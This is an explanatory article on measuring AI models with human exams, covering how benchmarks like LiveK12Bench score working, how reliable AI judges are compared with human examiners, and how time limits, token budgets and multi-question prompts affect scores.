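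GCSE process marks can give a candidate some credit even when the final answer is wrong. In LiveK12Bench, a wrong answer makes *O* zero and cancels the process mark too, so marking the working can only lower the score. The pupil who factorised 84 correctly and then slipped would get no marks.

The penalty is also the same size for every question. When the final answer is fully correct, the formula reduces to *V* − 1.5*e*, so one kind of error removes 30% of the marks on a five-mark question but only 7.5% on a 20-mark one. On a three-mark question, a correct answer with all three kinds of error would score −1.5, because the published formula has no minimum. Wang and colleagues chose the three-mark penalty and the equal weighting of process and outcome themselves, rather than taking them from an exam board.

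### Results by subject

Each cell shows accuracy, then the exam score, both out of 100. The averages weight the four subjects equally.

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.3 / 90.3 | 86.2 / 87.9 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 90.7 / 78.6 | 86.2 / 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.2 / 90.0 | 79.1 / 83.7 | 77.0 / 71.1 | 88.0 / 74.1 | 82.8 / 79.7 |
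| Kimi K2.5 | 85.0 / 87.8 | 81.6 / 85.4 | 77.2 / 71.8 | 86.7 / 73.2 | 82.6 / 79.6 |
| GPT-5 | 82.7 / 85.5 | 70.9 / 72.7 | 59.3 / 44.2 | 71.6 / 53.7 | 71.1 / 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.6 / 77.2 | 66.6 / 56.8 | 62.2 / 39.3 | 75.3 / 45.5 | 70.9 / 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 / 24.2 | 29.1 / 21.0 | 29.4 / 11.4 | 44.1 / 24.9 | 34.4 / 20.4 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, have almost the same average accuracy, but their exam scores are nine points apart. This is the best argument for marking the working, since a count of right answers would treat the two as equals. The order of the models hardly changes, though. Of the 12, only GPT-5 and GLM-5 clearly swap places. (Qwen3-VL-32B is hard to place because its chemistry score is evidently a misprint. It would require an outcome score of 107.6 out of 100.)

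In mathematics and physics, the four strongest models in the table score higher under exam marking than by accuracy, because they get partial credit for questions they don't fully solve. In chemistry and biology, every model scores lower under exam marking. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results in these subjects to the broader range of knowledge required and to long questions with several pictures and parts.

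But only some of the loss comes from errors in the working. The exam score is the average of the outcome and process scores, so we can calculate that GPT-5's outcome score in chemistry is 50.5. Official weights and partial credit lower its score from 59.3 to 50.5, which is more than half of the 15-point fall, and errors in its working lower it further to 44.2. In biology, the same two steps lower the score by 8.3 and 9.6 points.

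The flat penalty may also explain some of the difference between subjects. If the chemistry and biology papers have more questions worth two or three marks than the mathematics papers, the same number of errors would lower their process scores more.

The study's best-known result, reported in its abstract, is that GPT-5 fell from 79 to 53 when the researchers evaluated the rigour and efficiency of its working together. Neither number matches the main results, where GPT-5 averages 71.1 for accuracy and 64.0 for the exam score, a fall of seven points. The exam score doesn't include efficiency, so the 53 must come from a further calculation or a harder selection of questions. The seven-point fall is the better measure of how exam marking affected GPT-5's results across the four subjects.

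### Lucky guesses

To find out how often models reach the right answer by bad reasoning, Wang and colleagues selected 200 questions that seemed easy to guess. AI models proposed candidates, and people made the final choice. On these questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had an outcome score of 89.0 but a process score of 68.7. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.9 and 76.9, and GPT-4o scored 50.0 and 13.5. The researchers conclude that models frequently rely on lucky guesses.

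The gap between the two scores doesn't show how often right answers contain errors, because it is proportional to the penalty. If markers deducted one mark for each kind of error instead of three, Claude's gap would shrink from 20 points to about 7 with the same answers. The number of right answers that contain an error would be easier to interpret, but the study counts errors in right and wrong answers together.

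GPT-5's result is harder to use because the published figures conflict. Its outcome score is 83.0 and its process score 56.0, which should give an exam score of 69.5, but the reported exam score is 61.0. If the 61.0 and the process score are correct, the gap between the outcome and process scores is 10 points, not 27.

### Whole pages as input

Exam pages are harder for models to read than questions already typed out and cropped. Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 questions with awkward layouts, such as a diagram printed far from its question. They report that accuracy fell by 26 to 38 points when the models received page images. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 87.2% to 55.0%.

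The comparison is almost certainly not like for like. For all 12 models, the accuracy given for ordinary input matches, to the decimal, the model's accuracy on the full benchmark's mathematics questions. The outcome scores are also consistent with mathematics alone, because averaging them with the mathematics process scores reproduces the mathematics exam scores to within 1.5 points for 11 of the 12 models. But the awkward-layout set has 50 questions from each of the four subjects, and most models do worst in chemistry. The reported fall therefore seems to be based on comparing typed mathematics questions with page images of different questions, three quarters of them from other subjects.

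The fall shrinks from 32 to 28 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26 to 17 for Qwen3-VL-8B if it is measured from each model's average accuracy over four subjects. For GPT-5, the result depends on which of the study's tables is right, because one lists its accuracy on page images as 50.4% and another as 38%.

Even the corrected falls in score don't isolate the effect of layout, because the researchers chose these questions for their complicated diagrams and tables, which may make them harder in any format. A fair test would give the models the same 200 questions in both forms. It would probably still show some loss, since the judges traced many errors to misplaced or misread pictures, but the published results aren't enough to estimate its size.

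### Can the AI judges find the errors?

GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B served as judges. Three of them marked each answer, and no model marked its own. A judge could still mark a closely related model, so Gemini 3 Flash could judge Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-4o could judge GPT-5. As a candidate, GPT-4o got only 35% of the mathematics questions right. Judging was easier because it could compare each answer with the worked solution, but if an answer used an unusual method, GPT-4o would still have to follow the mathematics by itself.

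Wang and colleagues compared the AI panel's marking with that of two doctoral students, who independently identified errors in a sample of solutions. The panel agreed with the students on 89.6% of judgements, and the students agreed with each other on 93.2%. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, as 0.87 for the panel and 0.92 for the students. Those values look too high, because kappa should be clearly lower than raw agreement when chance alone produces a good deal of agreement. For a single GPT-5 judge, the two are the same, at 82.0% and 0.82.

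The models' ranking by process score was stable when the researchers split the questions by subject, type or difficulty, which suggests that it isn't mainly the result of random error. But a judge that consistently preferred one style of explanation would also produce a stable ranking, so stability can't show that the judges reward the right things.

### Proofs marked by people

The gap between getting final answers right and writing full arguments is clearest in mathematics contests. Each answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a whole number that a computer can check, while the USA Mathematical Olympiad requires complete written proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 olympiad to 11 of the best reasoning models of the time. These models already did very well on contests like the AIME, but the study found substantial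 limits in their ability to write rigorous proofs.

That result is now out of date. Later in 2025, models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. They scored below the five human contestants who got full marks. Google DeepMind's announcement, cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), describes the company's gold-medal standard as official.

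In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on the IMO problems, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. InternetUA reports that the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, and had a set period to submit solutions. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for marking.

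Official marking makes this much better evidence than a company's own assessment. The same report mentions an informal test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who said that four systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI had each scored 42 out of 42. The report doesn't mention who marked those proofs, and a marker who missed a gap would give a seven to a proof that deserved a five or a six.

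Full marks on six proofs, like the perfect scores on the Korean exam, are compatible with a wide range of error rates, here up to about four failed proofs in ten. Several systems got full marks in the same year, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the results. But the results don't show that any one system's next proof can go unchecked.

### How closely do examiners agree?

A proof is, at least in principle, either complete or not, but for most other written work two competent examiners will often give different marks. An AI judge of that work can therefore only be tested against uncertain marks. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites correlations between first and second markers on a British psychology degree that range from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units.

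The largest recent test with two human marks for every answer is by Fox and colleagues at Medly AI, a company that sells tutoring software. They used 32,534 answers to Medly's own GCSE-style mock exams, covering 328 questions in English, mathematics and the three sciences. Of these answers, 15% include handwriting. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. The AI models received the question, the marking scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction to mark it, with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

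Fox and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. If *D* is the average squared difference between two markers' marks, and *D*₀ is what that average would be if the marks were paired at random, then

kappa = 1 − *D*/*D*₀.

Identical marks give a score of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, one disagreement of four marks counts as much as 16 disagreements of one mark.

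| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners | Examiners with each other | Error-free marker with examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

A model can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other because the difference between two examiners' marks includes both of their errors, whereas a steadier marker adds little error of its own. The last column, which isn't in the study, shows roughly how high a marker's kappa with an examiner could be. If each examiner's mark is a true mark plus an independent error, and the examiners' kappa with each other is *k*, a marker who always gave the true mark would have a kappa of 2*k*/(1 + *k*) with each of them. The best models are above the human level in all three rows but below this ceiling.

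Fox and colleagues picked the best model for each subject after seeing the results, which favoured the models. The English result rests on only eight questions, and in mathematics the models' advantage over the examiners is barely distinguishable from zero. The company also has a commercial interest in concluding that AI is ready to mark. Still, most of the models were close to the examiners in the sciences and mathematics, so the finding doesn't depend only on which model was picked.

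### Undergraduate essays

Corsi and colleagues got much less encouraging results. They took 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had already marked, and gave them to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments and tested each model's best prompt on the rest. The highest kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. These figures include averages of the three models' marks, which did not reliably improve on the best single model.

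GPT-5.4 agreed most closely with the markers at Cambridge but was the weakest of the three models at Manchester Metropolitan by the same measure. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria did not improve any of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. Fox and colleagues' examiners and models worked from detailed schemes for individual questions, whereas a degree essay gets a single mark out of 100 under criteria that leave far more to judgement. This difference may explain much of the contrast.

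All three models bunched their marks together. When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. Across the three models, work that staff had marked below 50 got nearly 12 points too many, and first-class work got about 12 too few.

Errors in the human marks would produce some of this pattern even if the models marked perfectly, because an unusually high mark is more likely than others to be too high. But they can't produce all of it. If two human markers had a correlation as low as 0.47, an error-free marker's marks would still differ by about 4.7 points for every 10-point difference in the human marks.

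Using several judges, as LiveK12Bench does, would cancel errors only if the judges made different ones. Here, all three models erred in the same direction, either too harsh or too generous, on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models agreed most closely with each other and least closely with the staff.

The models also seemed to reward style more than human markers did. Measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and length, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks and 11.1% of that in the human marks. Averaging the models' marks removes random error, which exaggerates the contrast, but individual models showed it too. Long and complex sentences were associated with higher marks from the models but had no detectable association with the human marks.

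### AI judges and AI candidates

The clearest warning about AI judges comes from the 2025 exam for would-be members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to three AI systems. The systems worked under the official time limits on questions the researchers had not seen, but they could search a legal database, which human candidates could not. On the multiple-choice part, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik, a small Polish model, scored 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet answered only 30 of the 50 questions in time and got 20 right.

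The written part asks candidates to draft a judgment in a fictional case. The official examining committee marked the three drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. To pass, a draft needs 50 points and no fundamental errors.

| Candidate | Legal substance, committee / GPT-4o (out of 90) | Language, committee / GPT-4o (out of 10) | Total, committee / GPT-4o |
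|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 / 80 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 / 82 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik | 5 / 77 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The committee failed all three drafts, and GPT-4o would have given each a high pass. The committee and GPT-4o largely agreed about the language of the two stronger drafts but disagreed about the law. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave every draft 0 out of 30, while GPT-4o gave each 28. The committee found citations of articles that don't exist and, in GPT-4.1's draft, a legal problem that the case didn't contain. Its members admitted that the drafts had looked correct at first glance.

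Three drafts is a very small sample, and the models used as candidates and judge are now old. The AI systems took the exam after the human candidates had finished, so the committee presumably knew it was marking AI answers and may have been stricter. That could explain a few points of the difference, but hardly the 77-point difference for Bielik.

Newer AI judges are much better, at least in physics. Donaldson and colleagues, at University College London, had AI models mark GPT-4o's solutions to 18 university-level questions, and compared their marks with human marks. The table shows the marks each judge would be predicted to give a worthless solution and a perfect one, based on the straight line that best fits its marks.

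| Judge | Correlation with human marks | Predicted mark if humans gave 0% | Predicted mark if humans gave 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.46 | 88% | 99% |
| o3-mini-high | 0.84 | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 0.92 | 31% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 2% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.92 | 10% | 100% |

All five judges would recognise a perfect solution, but they differ on bad ones, and a test on mostly correct answers would not have shown that difference. The first two judges saw three solutions to the same question together, while the last three marked one solution at a time, so part of the improvement may come from the change in procedure.

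Partly correct work remained difficult to mark. In a separate test with handwritten solutions, one solution used 0.16 metres where the question gave 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small slip and gave 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1, judging that the error invalidated what followed. The researchers acknowledge that another examiner might well have agreed with Gemini's mark.

### Why agreement on pupils' work may not carry over

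A judge can agree with examiners about pupils partly for the wrong reason. Pupils who write fluently also tend to know more, so a judge that gives half its marks for fluency will still rank most pupils roughly correctly. If a pupil's answer deserves 40 for content and 45 for style, the judge gives it 42.5, which is nearly right. An AI answer with the same content but a style mark of 95 would get 67.5. The Polish drafts fit this pattern, since even GPT-4.1's failed draft read almost like a lawyer's.

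A correction based on pupils' work could make an AI's marks less accurate. Claude's marks on the psychology assignments were too low on average, and adding 3.9 points to each improved its agreement with the staff. But GPT-4o's marks for the Polish drafts were already at least 51 points too high, so adding points to them would increase the error.

AI judges and candidates may also share misconceptions, because developers train them on similar text. A judge is less likely to notice a mistake it would make itself. In the physics study, models that solved more text-based problems correctly also made smaller errors when marking imperfect work, but this correlation (−0.68) rests on only a few models.

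Even fair human examiners will find AI candidates harder to rank than pupils if the AI answers are close in quality. For example, each examiner's marks might have a random error with a standard deviation of 7 points. If the pupils' true marks have a standard deviation of 15, the marks of two such examiners will have a correlation of 15²/(15² + 7²), or 0.82. If the AI scripts' true marks have a standard deviation of only 3, the correlation between the same examiners' marks falls to 0.16. In GAOKAO-Eval, experienced examiners disagreed over AI answers, though closeness in quality is only one possible reason.

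The University College London mathematics study described earlier avoided some of these problems by mixing AI scripts with students' scripts and having the usual markers mark both. In the 2026 gaokao test, two teachers marked each written answer independently. Combining the two methods would show how much examiners disagree about AI scripts and about students' scripts under the same conditions. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that AI could be used for marking once its marks differ from human marks by no more than independent human markers differ from each other. Their study can't show whether any AI judge has met this standard, because it has only one human mark for each solution.

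## What do time limits and long papers measure in a model?

A time limit on a human exam tests how fluently candidates work and how well they choose what to attempt, and a long paper also tests endurance. Neither test carries over directly to a model, because its speed depends partly on its hardware and most researchers let it start fresh on each question. Many models get fewer answers right when one prompt contains several hard questions. The strongest models of early 2026 seem to be less affected, but hardly anyone has tested a model on a complete official paper in one session with a fixed budget.

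### Speed and endurance in people

Candidates for South Korea's CSAT mathematics paper have 100 minutes for 30 questions worth 100 marks, or one minute per mark. Someone who spends 12 minutes on a four-mark question with an even chance of solving it gains two marks on average. In the same 12 minutes, a candidate who needs three minutes for a three-mark question and gets 80% of them right would gain 9.6. The limit therefore rewards fluency, and also the judgement to leave a hard question for later. With *v*ᵢ for the marks on question *i*, and *p*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) for the chance of getting it right after *t*ᵢ minutes, a candidate with *T* minutes tries to maximise

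Σ *v*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ), where Σ *t*ᵢ ≤ *T*.

When a candidate divides the time in the best way, one more minute on any question they are working on would add about the same expected marks.

An exam's length matters separately from its time limit, because people tire. Reyes (2023), in *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, measured this fatigue using the records of 15 million candidates for the ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. The ENEM has 180 multiple-choice questions and an essay, and takes ten hours over two days with no scheduled breaks. Each day, candidates receive at random one of four booklets, which have the same questions in a different order within each subject. Reyes could therefore compare results on the same question when it came earlier or later.

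Moving a question one place later in the exam lowered the share of correct answers by 0.08 percentage points. Over the 90 questions of one day, this adds up to 7.1 points, a large effect when the average candidate gets 34.3% right. The 7.1-point figure is an extrapolation, because the subjects always came in the same order and so no question moved by more than 44 places.

Reyes then separated endurance from ability for each student. In simplified form, a student's chance of correctly answering a *k*th question of average difficulty is *a* + *bk*, where *a* is ability without fatigue and *b*, usually negative, is endurance. The average over *n* questions is *a* + *b*(*n* + 1)/2, so endurance affects the score more in a longer exam. At 0.08 points per question, fatigue lowers the average student's score by about 3.6 points over 90 questions and 1.8 over 45.

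Among students with the same ability and similar backgrounds, those whose endurance was one standard deviation higher earned 5.4% more early in their careers. The equivalent figure for ability was 15.4%. Endurance therefore seems worth measuring, but an exam that mixes it with ability may measure neither very well. Reyes calculates that halving the length of the ENEM would narrow the score gaps between richer and poorer students by more than a quarter and strengthen the correlation between scores and later outcomes by as much as 95%.

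Reyes acknowledges that the decline over a day may reflect motivation, grit and attention as well as tiredness. A student who ran short of time and guessed the last questions would show a similar pattern.

### Minutes, tokens and money

The same model can take one minute or ten to answer a question, depending on the chips it runs on and how busy the provider's servers are. Unlike a human candidate, a model can also work on every question at once, because the tester can run a separate copy for each. The whole paper then takes only as long as the slowest answer.

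*AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of AI agents on problems with checkable answers, notes that clock time depends partly on how long the provider takes to serve the model, the overhead of the surrounding software, the running of tools, and early stopping. Longer runs were not reliably more accurate. The researchers re-scored the same attempts under 17 lower time limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, software and benchmark, at least one of these limits kept at least 99% of the original accuracy, so the longest attempts evidently produced few correct answers.

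The choice of clock can change how models rank. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) compares three clocks on interactive tasks, where time normally passes while the model thinks. One clock runs in real time, one stops while the model thinks, and one adds a standard amount of time for each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word) the model produces. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the two streaming models among the six tested, came third and joint fourth in real time with high reasoning effort, but fifth and sixth by the token clock. *Realtime-Bench* suggests that fast servers may partly explain their real-time ranks.

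More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was stopped, but in real time it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16% to 8%. Similarly, a setting that would raise a model's score if it had more time could lower its score on an exam with a strict limit in minutes.

Models are also poor at estimating how long they take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models from four families to estimate their time on 68 tasks. Their estimates were four to seven times too long, often minutes for work that took seconds. Telling a model that it has 100 minutes therefore does little to help it plan. *Timely Machine* (2026) gives models a tool that shows the time elapsed, like the clock in an exam hall, and counts late answers to mathematics and science questions as wrong.

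A token budget avoids most of these problems. It limits the text a model may generate, including hidden reasoning, so server speed makes no difference and other researchers can apply the same limit. But the same budget isn't equivalent for every model, because companies divide text into tokens differently and a token from a very large model takes much more computation than one from a small model. A strict cap can also cut off a nearly finished answer, as happened to GPT-5 on LiveK12Bench's flowerbed question.

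A third possible limit is on spending. It partly accounts for a model's size, since large models usually cost more per token, and cost is often what a buyer cares about. But the price depends on the provider and may change from month to month while the model stays the same.

### The Korean mathematics paper of November 2025

Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed study of time and cost on a real exam, using the Korean CSAT of 13 November 2025. The English version of their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, describes testing 24 models on all 46 mathematics questions, which comprise the 22 that every candidate answers and eight from each of the three electives. All the models were released before the exam, and the team reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.

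The researchers varied the format (text, image, or text with separate figures) and the language of the instructions. Their main results are for the text format with Korean instructions. GPT-5 Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, got all 46 questions right. GPT-5 and the much smaller gpt-oss-20B each got 44. Newer models have since replaced all three.

A human candidate has 100 minutes for 100 marks. The models took all three electives, which brought the total to 152 marks, and the researchers allowed 152 minutes. They let every model finish, and then checked which answers had arrived in time. Claude 4.5 Haiku needed less than five minutes and GPT-5 Codex 72. Four models overran:

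| Model | Minutes for 46 questions | Score without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 161 | 89.1 |
| GLM 4.6 | 165 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 181 | 95.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 565 | 82.6 |

Pyeon and colleagues report that Kimi's score fell from 82.6 to 12.5 when late answers did not count, but these two figures appear to be on different scales. The researchers define scores as percentages of the 152 marks, yet no whole number of marks gives 82.6%. That figure matches 38 of the 46 questions, and the other scores in the main results also fit shares of questions. The 12.5 is exactly 19 of the 152 marks and doesn't match any whole number of questions.

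The fall is still large after allowing for this. Kimi must have lost between 19 and 32 marks on its eight wrong answers, so without a time limit it scored between 79% and 87.5% of the marks. But its exact score under the limit is doubtful. Nineteen marks come from five to eight questions, whereas at its average pace Kimi would have finished about 12 questions in 152 minutes. It may have been unusually slow at the start, or the calculation may contain another error.

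Qwen3's result is also odd. It reportedly lost about 24 points when the researchers cut its last nine minutes, while GLM 4.6 lost about three points when they cut its last 13 minutes. Qwen3 averaged three and a half minutes per question, so nine minutes should cover two or three questions, but a loss of 24 points requires at least nine questions.

The overruns depended on how the researchers ran the test. Their program waited for each answer before sending the next question. If it had sent all 46 at once, Kimi might have finished in time while taking just as long on each question. With instructions in English, Kimi also took 437 minutes instead of 565 and got four more questions right.

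Slower models were not clearly better. Across the 24 models, the correlation between time and score was 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero. More reasoning did help within a single model. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its score from 82.6 to 100, or eight more questions right, and used four to five times as many tokens. Asking for longer explanations made almost no difference. Medium effort typically scored two or three points below the top score, which is about one question. At its default setting, GPT-5 varied by two questions depending on the format and language, so the last increase in effort may not have been a real improvement.

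The cost of the whole paper ranged from less than one cent for gpt-oss-20B to $11.48 for Grok 4, which got only one more question right. The study also combines time and cost in one measure of efficiency:

efficiency = score / (minutes/152 + cost in dollars).

This treats 152 minutes as equal to one dollar. On that basis, gpt-oss-20B is the most efficient model, but Claude 4.5 Haiku would come first if only time counted.

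### Several questions in one prompt

The Korean study measured speed but couldn't measure endurance because it sent the model each question in a separate request. *QSTN* (2025), which presents software for giving questionnaires to language models, distinguishes three arrangements. A researcher can start a new conversation for each question, ask the questions one after another in the same conversation, or put them all in one prompt. A human exam paper is closest to the single prompt, since candidates can see all the questions from the start.

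Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, tested the single prompt on 34 models and seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They joined several consecutive questions together and told the model to answer them one by one. Every question appeared once in each position, so no question was always first or always last. This is similar to the rotation in Brazil's exam booklets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, a set of hard contest problems, by the number of problems in the prompt:

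| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 31.3 |
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 49.0 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 76.7 | 65.8 | 38.9 | 22.9 | 18.0 |
| o4-mini | 73.3 | 62.5 | 53.9 | 52.5 | 42.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.9 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 48.5 | 41.9 |

DeepSeek-R1 averages 81.7% when given one problem at a time and 52.5% when given two to five together. It leads on single problems, but o4-mini leads when there are five. Human candidates for the AIME get 15 problems at once.

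Combining easy questions lowered scores much less. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems mentioned earlier, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.2% both with single questions and with several. On MATH500, which is harder than GSM8K but easier than the AIME, combining questions widened the gap between models with similar single-question scores. Two models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, scored 93.0% and 94.6% on single questions. With several questions per prompt, they averaged 66.8% and 89.0%, which widened the gap from 1.6 points to 22.

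Asking several questions together widens the gap between models, which could be useful for exams that are now too easy to rank the best ones. But the wider gap reflects how well models handle several questions, not necessarily how good they are at mathematics. Some of the gap also came from the method used to extract the answers. When Pan and colleagues used an AI model for this instead of a fixed rule, the smaller model's MATH500 average rose by almost four points.

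### Output caps and overthinking

Running out of tokens probably doesn't explain the losses, at least for the two models that Pan and colleagues tested with a higher limit. They originally allowed reasoning models 32,000 tokens per response, which is 6,400 per problem when there are five. Raising the limit to 128,000 changed the larger model's score on AIME 2024 from 52.5% to 52.8% and the smaller model's from 16.5% to 16.2%. They didn't report the same check for DeepSeek-R1 or the other models in the table.

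The researchers attribute much of the loss to overthinking, which means continuing to reason and recheck long after it stops being useful. Weaker models used many of their tokens on the first problem. Models that did well, including DeepSeek-R1, used fewer tokens on it when other problems followed. Accuracy was higher for problems near the start of the prompt, and overall results were better when the easy problems came first, which is the order pupils are often advised to follow.

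Training affected how well models handled several questions in one prompt, separately from their mathematical ability. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters both scored 83.4% on single MATH500 questions. With nine questions per prompt, the one trained to reason briefly scored 67.1% and the other 22.4%. Further training on single problems could even lower scores on prompts with several questions. After such training, one 7-billion-parameter model improved from 93% to 95% on single questions but fell from 49% to 38% with nine per prompt.

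Models also skipped questions. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes solved the first problem and stopped, despite instructions to answer them all. In an exam, the unanswered questions would earn nothing. Someone who gives the model one problem at a time would never see this fault, so how much it matters depends on what the score is for.

*Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that combining questions can even be useful. With 15 questions in a prompt, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 2,973 to 689 tokens per question, with minimal effect on accuracy. In some cases the model answered a question concisely in a group but reasoned excessively when it got the same question alone. Pan and colleagues' AIME results may differ mostly because those questions were harder, since Pan and colleagues also found almost no loss on easy questions.

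Simple recall can also suffer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked models for up to five facts in one prompt and found that accuracy fell by about 5% with each later position. Accuracy was also higher after several correct answers in a row than after several mistakes. Earlier errors might cause later ones, but the same pattern would appear if a model knew some topics better than others.

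### Linked questions

Exam questions often have parts that build on each other. *R-Horizon* (2025) imitates this by replacing a number in each problem with one that depends on the answer to the previous problem. It reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.3% on single AIME 2025 problems and 24.6% on chains of five. But the two percentages measure different things, because a chain counts as correct only if all five answers are right.

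If the answers were independent, a model that solves 87.3% of single problems would get all five right 0.873⁵, or 51%, of the time. The scoring rule alone therefore explains more than half of the fall. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the same calculation gives an expected score of 72% on AIME 2024, close to its actual 69.2%. On AIME 2025, the expected score was about 67%, but the model scored 29.2%. These estimates are rough because problems differ in difficulty, but they suggest that a model's loss in a long session varies greatly between sets of problems.

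An exam board would not normally mark this way, as New York's rule for wrongly drawn graphs illustrates.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of linked problems, and its score on such pairs from AIME 2024 rose from 16.4% to 34.1%. Ordinary training on single problems raised it only to 16.7%. Training on pairs also raised the model's score on single problems from 48.3% to 65.4%, compared with 57.9% after ordinary training. A low score in a long session may therefore partly reflect a lack of practice with that format.

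### Tests on newer models

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave newer models several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt and marked only the answer to the last. All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on that last problem as the number of problems before it increased. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept more of their accuracy, but because of the expense the researchers tested them only with one problem and with four, far fewer than in a 46-question paper.

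Golikov and colleagues argue that a model's earlier reasoning distracts it from the current problem. When a model generates a token, a mechanism called attention determines how much weight each piece of earlier text receives. In the open models the researchers examined, the middle and later stages of processing gave 10% to 16.5% of this weight to earlier, irrelevant problems. This shows that the earlier problems remained part of the calculation, but it doesn't prove that they caused the mistakes. The closed models' better results suggest that their developers have found a way to reduce this distraction.

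Having a lot to read seems to matter less. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) filled the prompt with extra puzzles that the model didn't have to solve. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 44.2% with 400 extra puzzles (about 99,000 tokens) and 42.0% with 3,200 (about 790,000 tokens), a difference that could be due to chance. Even the smaller set made a very long prompt, so the experiment doesn't compare a long prompt with a short one. The result suggests that a current model could read a whole exam paper without difficulty, but the experiment didn't test whether it could work through all the questions.

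The test closest to a human exam comes from *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026). The model sees all the questions and their point values at once and can solve them in any order. Instead of a time limit, it has one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole set. When the reasoning ends, it gives its final answers in a separate step that doesn't count against the budget. Its score is the share of points it earns. The study concludes that reasoning models fail to ration their effort across questions.

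*R³-Bench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using contests in which a model may skip any problem but gets no credit for skipped ones. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) tries to teach the skill by training a model first to assess a problem before working on it, and then to divide a fixed token budget across a series of problems.

Shared budgets therefore test whether a model can identify the questions worth its effort. Separate questions cannot test this, because two models that differ in this ability could have the same average score.

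### How exam studies send their questions

Most researchers who use real exams have not tested this. Pyeon and colleagues sent questions separately, as did Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad. THPT-Ladder and LiveK12Bench do the same, as does GAOKAO-Eval in most subjects. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) also uses one prompt per question, then applies the exam's 65% pass mark to the total.

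Separate requests are easier to repeat and mark, and one failure doesn't ruin the rest of the paper. But none of these studies tests a sustained sitting, and their totals show how a model scores when it starts every question fresh. Such a total will be too high for a model that skips questions or spends too long on the first when given the whole paper. It could be too low for a model that overthinks single questions.

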